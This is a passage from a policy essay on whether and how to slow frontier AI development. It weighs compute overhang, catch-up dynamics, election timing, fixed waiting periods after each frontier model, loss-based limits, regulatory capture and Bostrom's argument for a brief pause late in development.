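Some useful work needs neither stronger models nor new laws. Amodei says that when Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, it moved staff to security and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). He doesn't say how serious the issues were. But stolen models would change who has advanced AI, so even a few weeks of security work could matter.

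### Whether developers would catch up

OpenAI once used the risk of an overhang as an argument for starting early. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, published in February 2023, it said that the safest combination was an early start and a slow transition. Starting sooner would leave fewer unused chips for developers to exploit all at once, and a slow transition would give people time to learn from each system and adapt. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI described as AI generally smarter than humans.)

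Later that year Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, looked for technologies that had stalled and then progressed unusually fast because other inputs had kept improving. He reported in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* that he had found no good example. This is some evidence against the idea that developers always make up for lost time. It is weaker evidence about AI, because AI depends more heavily than most technologies on a single input that other people keep improving and that a company can buy more of.

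New AI computing capacity doubles every nine months, according to Bogaart and colleagues. The total would grow about 2.5-fold during a one-year pause if chipmakers kept up that rate, though they might not, since they would have fewer customers. A pause that stopped companies from training large models but let them keep buying chips would create a much larger overhang than one that limited both training and chip purchases.

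OpenAI's pretraining may be a small example of catching up. Mowshowitz points out that the company's pretraining loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and then fell sharply. Most of the progress in between came from later stages of training. In *gw's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that once it fixed the problem, it could apply two years of ordinary research at once and use computing power it had already built up.

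If gw is right, part of the sevenfold acceleration reflects how slow the earlier period was. In METR's calculation, loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. Averaged over the four years to November 2026, it fell by about 0.047 a year, only about twice the earlier rate. The acceleration could still be real, and AI may have helped OpenAI catch up. According to Mowshowitz, Toby Ord has also worried that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI tested its models on a small amount of text.

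A delay can matter even if developers later make up all the lost time. Suppose they pause for a year and then work at twice the normal pace until they catch up, two years after the pause began. Until then they are up to a year behind schedule, and a law passed or a treaty signed during that time could make a lasting difference. The disadvantage is that they go through the second year's worth of progress in six months instead of twelve. If people need time with each new generation of models, they might have been better off without the pause.

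Events since 2023 only partly support OpenAI's argument. People got several years to study and use language models before AI began to speed up research substantially. But the early start didn't keep the transition slow. OpenAI's argument was mainly about starting while there were fewer unused chips, which does little to prevent the acceleration METR found, since that seems to come largely from AI doing research.

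### Elections and other outside dates

However fast AI develops, a new US Congress meets in January 2027 and the next presidential term begins in January 2029. Lotz writes that power is about to shift in Washington and that calls for restrictions on AI are growing.

Suppose that transformative AI is equally likely to arrive at any time in the four years from December 2026. A one-year delay would then have a 25% chance of moving its arrival into the next presidential term, a 90-day delay a 6% chance, and a 14-day delay a 1% chance. Short delays would therefore rarely change who is in office when it arrives, unless people expect the arrival within a much narrower period.

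Who is president when advanced AI arrives could matter a great deal, because presidents and their officials can enforce export controls, negotiate with China and decide how far to rely on a single company's models. The date of arrival is therefore important. But nobody choosing a delay in 2026 knows who will win the 2028 election or how the winner would use an advantage in AI, so the possible change of government is not a reason to prefer a later date.

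International agreements depend more on the technology, because governments negotiate about AI partly in response to what it can do. In September 2026 the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei (2026) welcomed this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but a hotline does not limit development. If governments do agree on a limit, its timing could matter as much as it did in York's account of the hydrogen bomb, in which a ban on testing would have been far more useful before the first test than after it.

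### Slowing everyone or slowing one company

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that would let people "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter was mainly about being able to slow everyone down, and did not specify when or by how much.

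Amodei called for an actual slowdown two months later. In the first essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer and that work on preventing its risks needed time to keep up. His November essay is more specific and proposes laws on risk assessment, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, and the pace of development. Under one proposal, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes stopping or pausing AI development, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

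For now, Anthropic has committed to waiting only 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier. *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that even a short wait stops a new model from immediately improving its successor and gives people more time to study it. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström compares the industry to a driver near the Grand Canyon in thick fog. He thinks the driver should stop, and that Amodei is offering only to slow from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour.

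Even 14 days overstates the delay, because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait. If each new model lets them work 1.5 times as fast as the one before, a company that waits loses only a third of the waiting period. The table also shows the total over six generations of models, the number Häggström assumes for a process of self-improvement.

| Waiting period for each model | Time lost for each model | Time lost over six models |
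|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 5 days | 4 weeks |
| 60 days | 20 days | 4 months |
| 90 days | 30 days | 6 months |

A company that is three months ahead and waits 14 days with each of the six models would lose about a third of its lead. If it waited 60 to 90 days each time, its closest rival would pass it. If a law imposed the same wait on every American company, they would all lose about the same amount of time and their order might not change. But Chinese developers would still close four to six months of an average seven-month gap, unless they waited too or depended on copying American models. This is probably the strongest reason to combine a domestic rule with an international one. In his first essay, Amodei recommended coordinating with China on safety while keeping export controls, which would limit how fast Chinese companies could use the time they gained.

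Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining its next model was larger. It was about half of a three-month lead, so the company lost significant ground if its rivals kept working. Some rivals may have slowed down too, since OpenAI's leaders say that it also paused training in 2026. Two companies that slow down at about the same time lose less ground to each other than either would by slowing down alone, but neither can count on the other to do so without an agreement or a way of checking.

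OpenAI has proposed a different kind of shared limit. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposes that developers compare their pretraining loss and use it to set safety standards. A company would not cross a given level of loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. The wait would depend on progress in safety rather than a fixed number of days, which better fits the argument about preparation. People would also have to agree on when a company had met the standard.

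In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic by publishing the company's loss figures and listing drawbacks of using such figures as a limit. Companies under such a limit would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, as Lorica explains, and could meanwhile find better training methods. The contrast between GPT-4o and o3 suggests that the first drawback is serious. The second is a form of overhang in which ideas accumulate instead of chips, so it would remain even if a law limited computing power.

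Critics have accused Amodei of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself, a charge he mentions in his first essay. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that competition makes AI more dangerous but doubts that the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing everyone down. A leading company has an obvious interest in a rule that preserves its lead.

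How much Anthropic would gain depends on the details of the rules. Testing, audits and resident evaluators cost a small company more in proportion to its income, so they could protect the largest developers. A waiting period that applies only to models advancing the frontier holds back the leader and leaves followers free to catch up. Amodei's proposals contain both kinds of rule. His willingness to delay his own company's training is some evidence that he means what he says, but it is not a reason to let the company judge its own compliance. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

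Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives a reason to prefer short delays late in development to long ones now. Under many of the assumptions he tries, the best plan for people alive today is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully. Researchers could learn the most about safety during that pause because they could study the actual system. By a rough calculation from his death rates, a 90-day delay would save lives on balance if it cut the risk of universal death by about 0.2 percentage points. Bostrom also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

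His plan works only if somebody can stop at the right moment. A company with a three-month lead could take one 90-day pause before its closest rival caught up, so it would have to know in advance which model was worth pausing for. If it paused too early, it would use up its lead on a less important system and have none left for a more important one. A rule that covered every serious developer would allow for such mistakes, since the companies could pause again without any of them falling behind.
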